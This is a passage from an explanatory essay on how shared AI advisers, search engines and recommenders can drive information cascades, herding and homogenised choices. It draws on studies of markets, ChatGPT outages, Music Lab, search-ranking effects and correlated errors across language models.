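The jumps in risk occur because the number of choices needed to start a cascade is a whole number. Suppose an AI user has just revealed the AI's answer by dissenting. If the AI's precision is below about 0.734, it takes two more choices in the AI's favour to start a cascade. Between 0.734 and 0.845, it takes only one, so fewer independents reveal what they know before the cascade starts. Above 0.845, the cascade starts immediately, and no further independents reveal what they know. The AI's precision has to rise another 4.7 percentage points after the first jump, and 3.8 after the second, before the risk falls back to its level before that jump.

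Such jumps also occur without AI. *Impact of Fake Agents on Information Cascades* (2020) studied fake participants who try to steer a crowd towards one option. Their chance of success drops abruptly when their share passes certain thresholds, so adding more of them can make them less likely to succeed.

Without AI, the chance of a wrong cascade at this precision was 15.5 percent if people settled ties by their own signals. The AI lowers that risk once its own precision reaches about 0.80, loses the advantage at 0.845 and regains it at higher precision. The risk in this range is lowest with an AI that is just too weak to settle the choice by itself. If people settled ties by coin toss instead, the risk without AI was 24.7 percent, and every AI in the table improves on that. The risk also depends on how many owners use the AI. With an AI of precision 0.80, it is 15.6 percent when a tenth of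 owners use it and approaches the AI's own error rate of 20 percent when nearly all of them do.

### If everyone sees the AI's answer

Wang's AI users have no evidence of their own, unlike most people who ask a chatbot. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which everyone has a private impression and also sees the AI's answer. Its example is a social network that shows users an AI's verdict on a news story alongside earlier users' judgements.

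If the AI is at least as accurate as one person's impression, the first user should follow it regardless of their own impression. Their choice then tells the second user nothing new, so the second should also follow the AI, as should everyone after them. The crowd is therefore wrong as often as the AI. If the AI is less accurate than one person, early users still rely on their own impressions, but a single judgement that agrees with the AI is enough to start a cascade.

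When each user's private signal is right 70 percent of the time, a crowd without AI is wrong 15.5 percent of the time. If the users consult an AI less accurate than they are, the crowd is wrong 19 to 25 percent of the time. The error jumps to 30 percent when the AI is exactly as accurate as the users, then falls steadily as the AI improves. The crowd does better than it did without AI only when the AI is right more than about 84.5 percent of the time. An AI that is right 80 percent of the time would therefore leave the crowd worse off, even though it is more accurate than any one user's private signal.

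How often the crowd is wrong depends on how much people trust the AI as well as how accurate it is. Suppose the AI is right 75 percent of the time. If everyone defers to it, the crowd is wrong 25 percent of the time. If everyone treats its advice as slightly weaker evidence than their own impression, the crowd is wrong only 18 percent of the time, because some private impressions still affect what the crowd chooses.

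Lu and colleagues then fitted their model to an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of eleven people, who judged whether news stories were real. The AI was right 75 percent of the time and people's own impressions 51.5 percent, so perfect reasoners would have followed the AI from the start. In the version where people formed an impression before seeing the AI's verdict, they gave the verdict about half as much weight as their impression, but as much as three or four earlier judgements by other people. In the version where they saw the verdict first, they gave it as much weight as about six earlier judgements. A minority trusted the AI more than themselves, and one such person at the start of a sequence is enough to start a cascade.

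So the average participant did not simply defer to the AI, but it still swayed the crowd. When the AI was wrong, crowds that had seen its advice were right well below 50 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent for crowds without AI.

### Do people discount echoes?

The echo-discount effect occurs only if people know how many others use the AI and adjust for it. Someone looking at a neighbour's garden doesn't know that number or how to adjust for it. *Sequential Learning under Informational Ambiguity* (Chen, 2026) examines a related problem, in which people are unsure how good others' information is and judge each option by its worst case. With enough of this uncertainty, cascades are almost certain to form. When private signals have limited strength, even a little uncertainty can trigger a cascade where standard theory predicts none.

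People also make mistakes when they know exactly how the information overlaps. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate a number from four computers' signals. In one condition, participants saw the first computer's signal and three reports, each the average of that signal and one of the others. They could recover the other three signals by doubling each report and subtracting the first signal. Averaging the four numbers on the screen instead gave the first computer's signal 62.5 percent of the weight, when it should have had 25 percent. In one task the true number was 10,000. Averaging the four signals gave 7,232, and averaging the four numbers on the screen gave 4,888.

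The study scored each participant from 0 for a full correction to 1 for simple averaging. The median was 0.68, compared with 0.05 in a control group whose information did not overlap. Some participants corrected almost fully, but most corrected very little. Tripling the payment barely changed the median (0.65), and Enke and Zimmermann found no improvement over ten rounds. In a simpler version of the task, the median fell to zero. Most participants had the necessary mathematical skills, and drawing their attention to the underlying signals had large effects, so the main difficulty seems to be noticing the problem.

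This mistake may be more common with chatbot advice, because the participants had clear instructions about who had reported what, while people on a street or a social network usually have no such record. Markets don't necessarily correct it. In an experimental asset market, Enke and Zimmermann found that correlation neglect affected market outcomes as well as individual beliefs.

People did better in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018). Each participant had a private number and had to estimate the sum of all the numbers so far, including their own. When participants went one at a time, they could get the right answer by adding their own number to the previous person's entry. Three-quarters did this, and double counting by the others caused only mild losses.

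In a second version, four people moved at once. Each person in the second group should add up the first four entries and then add their own number. Members of the third group then see four recent entries that all contain the first group's numbers. To count each earlier number once, they should add up those four entries and subtract the first group's total three times. Someone who added up all eight entries would count each of the first group's numbers five times. This version is closer to the chatbot case, where many people draw on one source at about the same time and have to give some of what they see negative weight to correct for the repetition.

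Eyster and Rabin's theoretical model in *Rational and Naive Herding* considers people who neglect the influence of earlier choices on later ones, and so treat each choice as evidence of only that person's private information. Such people end up fully confident, and they can settle on the wrong option even in settings where fully rational people never would. On average, seeing others' choices can leave them worse off than not seeing them.

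### How neglect changes the result

People who overlook the shared AI give matching choices too much weight, because many of those choices repeat the same advice. Suppose 80 percent of owners use an AI that is right 60 percent of the time, and the rest rely on private signals that are right 70 percent of the time. The first two owners choose A. An independent owner who accounts for the shared AI gives A a 64 percent chance of being right, so a private signal for B still outweighs the earlier choices. This owner would need to see six matching choices in a row before ignoring that signal. An owner who treats the earlier choices as independent judgements gives A an 84.5 percent chance and chooses A after seeing only two, even with a private signal for B.

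Neglect also weakens the main benefit of a strong AI. Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time and favours B, but three owners have already chosen A. A rational AI user knows that only the first choice carried any evidence, which gives odds of seven to three for A, and follows the AI, whose answer gives odds of nine to one for B. An AI user who counts all three choices as evidence gets odds of about thirteen to one for A. These outweigh the AI's answer, so the user chooses A too, and the other owners never see the dissent that would have corrected them.

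Huck and Oechssler found in the laboratory that people rely too much on their own signals, which has the opposite effect to neglect. No experiment has measured which mistake is larger when people know that some of their neighbours have asked the same chatbot. Still, neglect makes the pessimistic results above more likely. It also makes it harder to rely on the optimistic results, which depend on people recognising when a choice came from the AI.

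### AI traders that do not follow the crowd

So far the AI's answer has been fixed from the start, but an AI that sees what others have chosen could also copy them. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models do this when they trade. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, using language models in place of the original 32 participants, who were finance professionals in London.

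The traders bought and sold an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each could receive a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time, and all saw the earlier trades and the current price. They said in advance what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. Choosing the same trade in both cases counts as cascade trading, because the private signal doesn't affect the decision.

In one version, everyone knew that traders had real information, and the price adjusted fully to each trade, so copying was never the most profitable choice. After two purchases, for example, the price is 84.5. A trader with a bad signal values the asset at 70 and should sell, while a trader with a good signal values it at about 93 and should buy. In the other version, the price adjusted slowly because the dealer who set it thought the traders probably had no information. Earlier trades could then contain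 information that the price didn't yet reflect, and copying was sometimes the most profitable choice.

The latest version of the study, from 2026, averages results from four models: two versions of Claude, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. According to Hansen and Lee, cascade trading made up 9.4 percent of the models' decisions and 19 percent of people's when the price adjusted fully. When the price adjusted slowly, the models did no cascade trading, while the figure for people was 12 percent. In an early draft with three models, their range was 0 to 5 percent. When the models ignored their signals, they always traded against the crowd.

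The models avoided herding partly because they made a mistake, which makes this result less reassuring. They tended to value the asset from their own signal alone, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, and to ignore the information in earlier trades. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7's strategy was to buy after a good signal and sell after a bad one. The correct valuations were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. The same mistake explains the trades against the crowd, since a model that never values the asset above 70 will sell at any higher price.

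After the researchers explained when herding was profitable, the models followed the crowd in 47 percent of decisions in the slow-price market. Their average profit rose from about 4 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Trading firms have good reason to give their AI such guidance, and a model that reasons better may find the profitable strategy without it. The four models tested are also old. The results from minimal instructions may therefore not describe the AI that trading firms would use.

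Language models can also herd because of how they are combined with other software. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) paired language models with a program that uses Bayes's rule to update beliefs from earlier agents' choices. They proved that a sequence of such agents falls into a cascade, and found herding in tests on hate-speech detection and product reviews.

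### Alike without copying

An adviser that doesn't use information about other people's choices can still lead everyone who asks it to make the same choice, as with the ten owners who asked the chatbot at home. In the trading experiment, each AI trader received its own private signal, so traders who followed their signals could make different decisions. A thousand investors who ask one chatbot about the same company announcement share a signal, and may all sell on its advice.

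The trading experiment contains small examples of this. In one round, all the Claude 3.5 traders planned not to trade after a bad signal, because each would have valued the asset at exactly the current price of 30. In another test, the researchers reversed the usual colors, using red for good news and green for bad. Claude 3.5 then got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good, while Claude 3.7 gave much the same answers as before. The Claude 3.5 traders made the same mistake because they were the same model, not because they had copied each other.

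Hansen and Lee find that AI traders herd less, but they define herding as ignoring private information to follow the market, and they do not study the risks of many traders using one model. AI could therefore still make people trade more alike, even if their finding is correct.

### When ChatGPT went down

ChatGPT's unexpected outages let researchers see what happens in real markets when many people lose the same adviser at once. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) compared trading during outages with normal trading. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6 percent during eight major outages in 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where the study began. So investors were using ChatGPT enough for its absence to affect trading volume.

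Some evidence also suggests that small investors were following ChatGPT's opinions. A team including Xiumin Martin compared investors' trades with the sentiment that AI found in company information. According to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), small investors' trades began to match that sentiment almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and matched it less during outages.

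Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) looked for herding more directly by studying 2,340 American stocks during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. It compared each outage with the same times of day on the previous five trading days. During outages, one common factor explained 11.4 percent of short-term price movements across the market, compared with 17.0 percent at other times. Volatility fell by about 9 percent, and its market-wide part fell by 27.5 percent. Xiaoxue He argues that ChatGPT normally makes investors' beliefs more alike, so their mistakes no longer cancel out.

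The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The study includes more than 1.5 million observations, but market-wide movements affect all stocks together, so the evidence on those movements comes from only 21 outages. Small investors' trading volume fell by just 5.6 percent, which seems too little to explain so large a fall in market-wide volatility. The most direct measure of one-sided trading, the gap between small investors' purchases and sales, did not change significantly. The study also had no record of what investors asked or which of them used ChatGPT.

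Cheng and colleagues also found that trades moved prices less and returns varied less during outages, but they take this as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading. In their data, trading with AI help made share prices more informative in the long run. He replies that some of the price movements associated with small investors' selling reverse within days, as they would after an overreaction. But buying shows no such pattern, and the evidence that outages weaken the reversal is statistically marginal.

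Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 provides evidence against herding. A study by Even-Tov and colleagues reportedly found that the ban made investors' holdings more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, so ChatGPT may have helped them diversify. The ban also reduced the supply of information. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that Italian analysts used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms.

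The effect may differ between groups of investors. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, compared two online investment communities. On Seeking Alpha, which publishes investment analysis, AI-assisted posts predicted returns, and AI use was associated with more informative trading by small investors. On Reddit's WallStreetBets, AI-assisted posts were more emotional, were associated with the spread of sentiment between users, and were followed by higher volatility. An earlier version of the study also found that Seeking Alpha users disagreed less when they used AI. Since trading also became more informative, some of that agreement may have come from better information.

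## What did search engines and recommender systems do to collective choice?

Long before chatbots, millions of people relied on the same search engines, bestseller lists and recommendation software. Experiments show that showing people what others chose makes success more unequal and harder to predict, and that biased search results can change people's opinions. But crowds often recovered from early mistakes, and search engines seem to have concentrated attention less than their critics feared.

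### One music market, run several times

In an ordinary market, nobody can tell how much of a hit's success comes from its quality and how much from an early lead, because we see only one outcome. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round this by running several copies of the same market. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site assigned the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads and developed separately.

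The experiment had two versions. In the first, the songs appeared in random order with the counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the results in more detail:

| In the eight worlds with counts | Random order | Sorted by popularity |
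|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Inequality of downloads (Gini coefficient) | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all songs have equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. It was 0.19 among visitors to the second version who saw no counts.

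The researchers measured unpredictability as the average gap between a song's market shares in two different worlds. These gaps were larger than those between random halves of the visitors who saw no counts. Sorting the songs increased unpredictability by about half, although the increase just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Watts later gave the example of *Lockdown*, by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another.

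Quality still mattered, in that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Salganik and Watts describe a paradox much like the one in the bridge example. The counts give each visitor useful information, but when visitors use it, their downloads become less informative about which songs people like.

The counts worked mainly by directing attention. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012) and found that popularity affected which songs people played, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. In a third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, visitors to the worlds with counts played about twice as many songs each, and success was more predictable. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening kept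 good songs from going unnoticed.

We can learn only a limited amount about advice from Music Lab, because its visitors could check the crowd's opinion in three minutes by playing the song. A homeowner can't try out two solar installers before choosing one, so a wrong recommendation is harder to detect.

### One planted vote

Music Lab's counts were true, but Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested what happens when the first piece of social information is random. They worked with a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, according to MIT News, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments. Some comments got one positive vote as soon as they appeared, some got one negative vote, and the rest served as a comparison group.

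A planted positive vote made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised the comment's final rating by 25 percent on average. Planted negative votes had no lasting effect overall because some users added more negative votes while others corrected the rating, and the two reactions cancelled out, as Taylor (2013) explains in a *Science* paper on social influence bias. He and his co-authors found little sign that the planted votes had merely attracted a different kind of voter, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

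So an error in a shared display can grow even if nobody had any reason to make it. Readers, however, resisted false criticism much better than false praise. A chatbot that wrongly recommends a product may therefore do more lasting damage to a crowd's judgement than one that wrongly criticises it, though a vote on a comment differs greatly from advice about a purchase.

### Do wrong favourites last?

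In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up to the first Music Lab experiments, Salganik and Watts (2008) deliberately misled some visitors about which songs were popular. They let two worlds develop normally for a while and then inverted the ranking, so that the most popular song got the count and position of the least popular, the second most popular swapped with the second least popular, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered.

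Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that such recoveries are normal. In the inverted worlds, the best song started at the bottom of a long list and the worst at the top. Yet among the second half of visitors after the swap, the best song had 75 downloads to the worst song's 74 in one world, and 99 to 58 in the other.

He argues that, in general, an inferior option keeps its lead only if its share of new choices is at least as large as its share of past choices. Suppose 15 percent of people would choose option A without seeing anyone else's choice, but by chance 95 percent of the first group chose it. If later groups choose A at a rate halfway between 15 percent and its share of all past choices, 55 percent of the second group choose it. If the groups are the same size, A's share of all choices is then 75 percent, so only 45 percent of the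 third group choose it. A's share keeps shrinking until it is back at 15 percent.

Most experiments that van de Rijt reanalysed followed this pattern. In one version of the urn game from the first section, when about 90 percent of the earlier guesses participants saw were wrong, they guessed wrong 77 percent of the time. As in the earlier urn experiments, they relied on their own evidence more than theory recommends, which kept the cascade from becoming permanent. In another study, van de Rijt and his co-authors gave Kickstarter projects zero, one or four donations. Projects given four later attracted about eight times as many donations as those given none, but the groups did not differ in how many projects reached their funding goal.

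The Music Lab data support him less well for songs sorted by popularity. He compared each world's popularity ranking with the ranking by visitors who saw no download counts, separately for early and late downloads. With songs in random order, the average correlation rose from 0.63 for early downloads to 0.78 for late ones, about as high as it would have been without social influence. With songs sorted by popularity, it rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, below the 0.75 expected without social influence, and in one world it fell. The sorted list is closer to how most websites present items.

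Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment with seven choices between two pictures, songs or texts. He gave the less preferred option a false lead each time, but the preferred one always overtook it eventually.

However, "preferred" here means preferred by people who choose independently, and a shared adviser makes people's choices less independent. In the example above, the crowd drifted back to 15 percent because that was the share who would have chosen A by themselves. If they have all asked the same chatbot and it favours A, perhaps 60 percent would choose A without looking at anyone else, and the same process would take the crowd to 60 percent and keep it there. The process can correct for bad luck among the first few people, but not for an error that keeps reaching everyone who arrives.

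### Ranked results and undecided voters

A search engine can send the same error to everyone who asks. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), Epstein and Robertson tested how much the order of search results could sway 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read about the candidates, said whom they would vote for, used a mock search engine and then answered again. Everyone had access to the same web pages, but some saw the pages favouring one candidate first. According to the study's summary, voting preferences shifted by "20% or more", and the shift was higher in some groups.

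That percentage is the increase in supporters of the candidate favoured by the ranking, relative to that candidate's original supporters rather than to all participants. Zweig's *Watching the watchers* illustrates this with the first experiment, in which Americans chose between two Australian politicians they barely knew. In one group of 34, support for the favoured candidate rose from 8 to 22. In the second group, where the ranking favoured the other candidate, support for that candidate rose from 23 to 24. Across both groups, the favoured candidates gained 15 supporters on top of the original 31, an increase of 48 percent, but those 15 were only 22 percent of the 68 participants.

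The study in India is a better guide to elections, because it took place just before a real one and the participants knew the three candidates. The favoured candidates started with 728 supporters and gained 77, which is an increase of 10.6 percent and equals 3.6 percent of all 2,150 participants. According to Zweig, the 20 percent figure comes from leaving out people who had turned against the candidate the ranking favoured, on the theory that a search engine could learn not to show them biased results. The 80 percent figure comes from one of many subgroups, where a large effect can easily arise by chance.

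Even 3.6 percent could decide a close election, as Zweig acknowledges. But the study in India had no control group, and participants answered right after a single search session. Voters in a campaign also hear from friends, journalists and the other side, and have weeks to change their minds again. Search engines also rarely return a page of results sorted from one candidate's supporters to another's.

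Later tests have given mixed results. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) applied the same design to artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of sexual orientation, with 1,137 Americans who had no strong opinion on the topic. Support for the favoured view rose by 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 percent. For artificial intelligence, it rose from 124 to 155 of 246 people, or about 13 percentage points. Epstein's own group collected the data, in 2016 for the first two topics.

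In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, an independent team (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) gave people with mild opinions balanced sets of search results in differently biased orders. The order made no difference to how far their opinions moved, but people seemed to move towards whichever view was more common among the pages they opened. If that is right, a ranking sways people by influencing what they read, and someone who reads a few results from each side is fairly well protected.

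Field experiments on social media feeds avoid some weaknesses of a mock search engine because people use their own accounts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts up or down in users' feeds on X for ten days before the 2024 American election. This changed users' warmth toward the opposing party by about two points on a hundred-point scale.

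In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned American users to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues. Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect, apparently because users still followed the accounts they had found through it. The ChatGPT outages described earlier might not reveal a similar lasting effect, since people keep their existing beliefs during a few hours without ChatGPT.

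### Does search make popular pages more popular?

Search engines rank pages partly by how many other pages link to them. People find the top pages, some link to them, and those pages rise further. Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact of Search Engines on Page Popularity*, modelled this loop and estimated that a new page would take about sixty times as long to become popular if people found pages only through search as it would if they followed links at random.

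Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) tested the prediction against web traffic in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* and found the opposite. If people only followed links, a site with ten times as many incoming links as another should get ten times the traffic. If everyone relied on search and the feared loop operated, it should get about 63 times as much. In the data, it got only about six times as much, so attention was spread more evenly than it would have been without search engines.

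Their explanation is that people search for different things. A small site about repairing accordions would rank low in a list of the whole web, but it may come first when someone asks about accordions. People with thousands of different narrow questions therefore end up at thousands of different sites, even though one company ranks them all.

The traffic data are two decades old and include visits that had nothing to do with search. The explanation should also apply to chatbots, since a model that answers a million different questions need not make a million people think alike. But when many people ask the same question, as the ten owners did about solar panels, that variety no longer protects them, and a search engine's top result reaches everyone just as a chatbot's answer does.

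### More variety for each person, less for everyone

Recommender systems suggest products, songs or videos based on what a user and others have chosen before. They can make each person's choices more varied while making the whole population's choices less varied. For example, a hundred readers might each read a different book. A recommender then suggests the same bestseller to all of them, and they all read it. Each person has now read two books instead of one, but half of all reading is of a single book, and any two readers share half of their reading.

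Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) showed in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* how recommenders can concentrate sales on popular products even when nobody intends to promote bestsellers. Many recommenders rely on past sales and have little data on products that few people have bought, so they lead people to products that are new to them but already popular with others. Lee and Hosanagar (2019) confirmed the pattern in a randomised experiment with more than a million users of a North American retailer's website. "Customers who bought this also bought" recommendations made total sales less diverse, although individual customers' purchases could become more diverse.

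Simulations in *How algorithmic confounding in recommendation systems increases homogeneity and decreases utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) suggest that the problem grows when a system learns from choices it has already influenced. Users' choices then become more alike than their tastes would explain, without the recommendations getting better.

Spotify showed the opposite pattern. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, gave some users podcast recommendations based on their own listening history and showed others the podcasts most popular with people of similar age and background. Personalised recommendations increased podcast listening by 29 percent. Each user's listening became about 12 percent less diverse, but diversity across all users rose by about 6 percent as people settled into narrower niches that differed from one another.

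The studies used different comparisons, which helps reconcile their findings. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with no recommendations, whereas Holtz and colleagues compared them with popularity lists shared by large groups. Personalised suggestions may well make people's choices less varied than if everyone searched alone, but more varied than if everyone saw the same list. A chatbot that gives all its users much the same answer is more like Spotify's popularity lists than its personalised recommendations.

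Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They regard recommenders as the closest analogy to language models, but point out that a recommender adapts to each user, while developers mostly tune a language model to the preferences of all users together. Recommenders are therefore more likely to divide people into separate groups, and language models to pull everyone in one direction. In their view, a model that adapted to each user would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. That would make different people's errors less alike, but it might not help the individuals. They also note that systematic reviews of recommenders' echo chambers have reached no firm conclusion.

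### A list and a single answer

A page of search results lists rival sources. Even someone who clicks only on the first can see that others exist, and two people with the same page may open different links. A chatbot usually resolves any disagreement between its sources before answering, and its answers cover a narrower range of claims than ordinary web search results do.

Google's AI Overviews combine a written answer with a list of links. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, 2025). They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. Google does not add summaries at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of questions that trigger them. Users clicked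 on a source inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits to pages with one, so few readers went on to compare the sources behind it.

Epstein's group has also tested single answers. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes experiments with biased answer boxes above search results and with a simulated voice assistant. One biased reply from the assistant increased support for the favoured candidate by more than 40 percent, and several replies increased it by more than 65 percent. These figures use the measure Zweig criticised, and the participants again knew little about the candidates. Still, they suggest that one spoken sentence can sway uninformed people about as much as a whole session with a biased list, which increased support by 48 percent in the experiment Zweig worked through.

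Popularity counts also differ from chatbots in that they show people what others chose. Visitors can copy those choices, which can start a cascade, but the counts can also help them recover from one. In Music Lab, every download of a good song raised its count and made the crowd's mistake a little easier for the next visitor to notice. A chatbot's answer doesn't show other users' choices, which removes one way for a wrong cascade to start. It also removes this means of recovery, because when one user rejects the answer, the next user gets no hint of it.

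Music Lab also had eight worlds, and a song's average success across them was closely related to its appeal because the accidents of one world partly cancelled those of another. People who all consult one model are like someone who can see only one of those worlds.

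## How alike are the answers that different people get?

People who ask AI models the same open-ended question usually get similar answers, even when the models come from different companies. Different models also give the same wrong answers much more often than they would by guessing at random, so a second model is a weaker check on the first than it appears. Researchers disagree about how much of this shared error comes from similarities between the models and how much comes from questions that anyone would find hard.

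Good models should agree on easy questions because they answer them correctly, so the most useful test of independence is how often models agree when they are wrong.

### One request, fifty answers

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so two people who type the same question rarely get exactly the same text. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the answers vary. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They used software that turns the meaning of a text into a list of numbers and scores how similar two texts are. Identical texts score 1, and randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

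When a model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. The average between OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was 0.81. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same nine-word motto.

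The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a chart of the answers, most fell into a large group that compared time to a river or a smaller group that compared it to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* with 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent. There were 35 other comparisons, most of them rare. Two people who each got one of these answers at random would both get a river about 65 percent of the time. Across twelve topics, answers from the same model again had an average similarity of about 0.8, so the newer models were no more varied by this measure.

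Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that such scores establish a "hivemind". Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a format, which raises their score even if their ideas differ. For example, an answer that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief would score as fairly similar. The researchers found that pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's comparison with unrelated answers therefore made the models look more repetitive than they were. But it didn't create the whole effect, since pairs in that study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

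Neither study compared the models with people. Time as a river is an ancient metaphor, and a hundred people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline. Wenger and Kenett compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025).

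The wording of a request also affects how varied the answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Among answers with an identifiable main idea, the share that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, although the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. These tests sent every model the same short sentence, so people who describe their own situation in their own words may get more varied answers than the tests suggest.

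### How many different claims?

Most advice depends on claims about the world, which, unlike metaphors, can be right or wrong. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured the variety of such claims in answers from 27 models. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, and the newest OpenAI model was GPT-5. The prompts covered 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, with 200 different wordings for each topic. Software split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped together those that meant the same thing.

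To measure variety, the study borrows a formula from ecology. If group *i* contains a share *p*ᵢ of all the claims, the diversity is

exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

The diversity of a set of claims is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. For example, three claims with shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent have a diversity of 2.8 rather than 3, because one is more common than the other two.

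GPT-5 gave the most varied answers, with an average diversity of 2,621 per topic. The top 40 Google results were 18.7 percent higher, at 3,110. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release about the study, describes GPT-5 as 18.7 percent less varied than Google, but on these figures it was about 16 percent less varied. Wright and colleagues consider the gap a minimum because their sample of web pages was too small to capture the full variety of the search results.

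It is harder to tell what the gap means for users. Few people read 40 pages on a topic, and if most searchers open the same one or two, they may get less varied information than the comparison implies. The extra claims on the web probably also include more false ones, but the study did not measure accuracy.

Newer models gave more varied answers than older ones in every family except Qwen. Letting models draw on web pages also raised the diversity of a typical model's answers, from about 940 to about 1,600. But larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text and so reproduce the same facts more reliably.

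For topics tied to a particular country, the researchers compared the answers with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more in five of the eight countries, and there was no significant difference in the other three. All the requests were in English, so people who ask in English may get the English-language account of an event even if it happened in their own country.

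### Wrong in the same way

Kim and colleagues tested whether models make the same mistakes. In one set of exam results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, models that were both wrong matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

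Two models that err independently can still choose the same wrong option more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose 70 percent of all mistakes go to one option and 15 percent to each of the other two. When both models are wrong, they will choose the same option 53.5 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²). A well-designed exam has many tempting wrong options, so a match rate of 60 percent doesn't by itself show that the models are unusually alike.

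More accurate models had more similar errors. On the four-option questions, the study's analysis predicts a match rate of 60 percent for two models of average accuracy from different companies. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to about 74 percent. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. Checking one leading model against a rival company's leading model may therefore provide less independence than comparing two mediocre models from the same company. The accurate pair may still give the same wrong answer less often overall, because each model is wrong less often.

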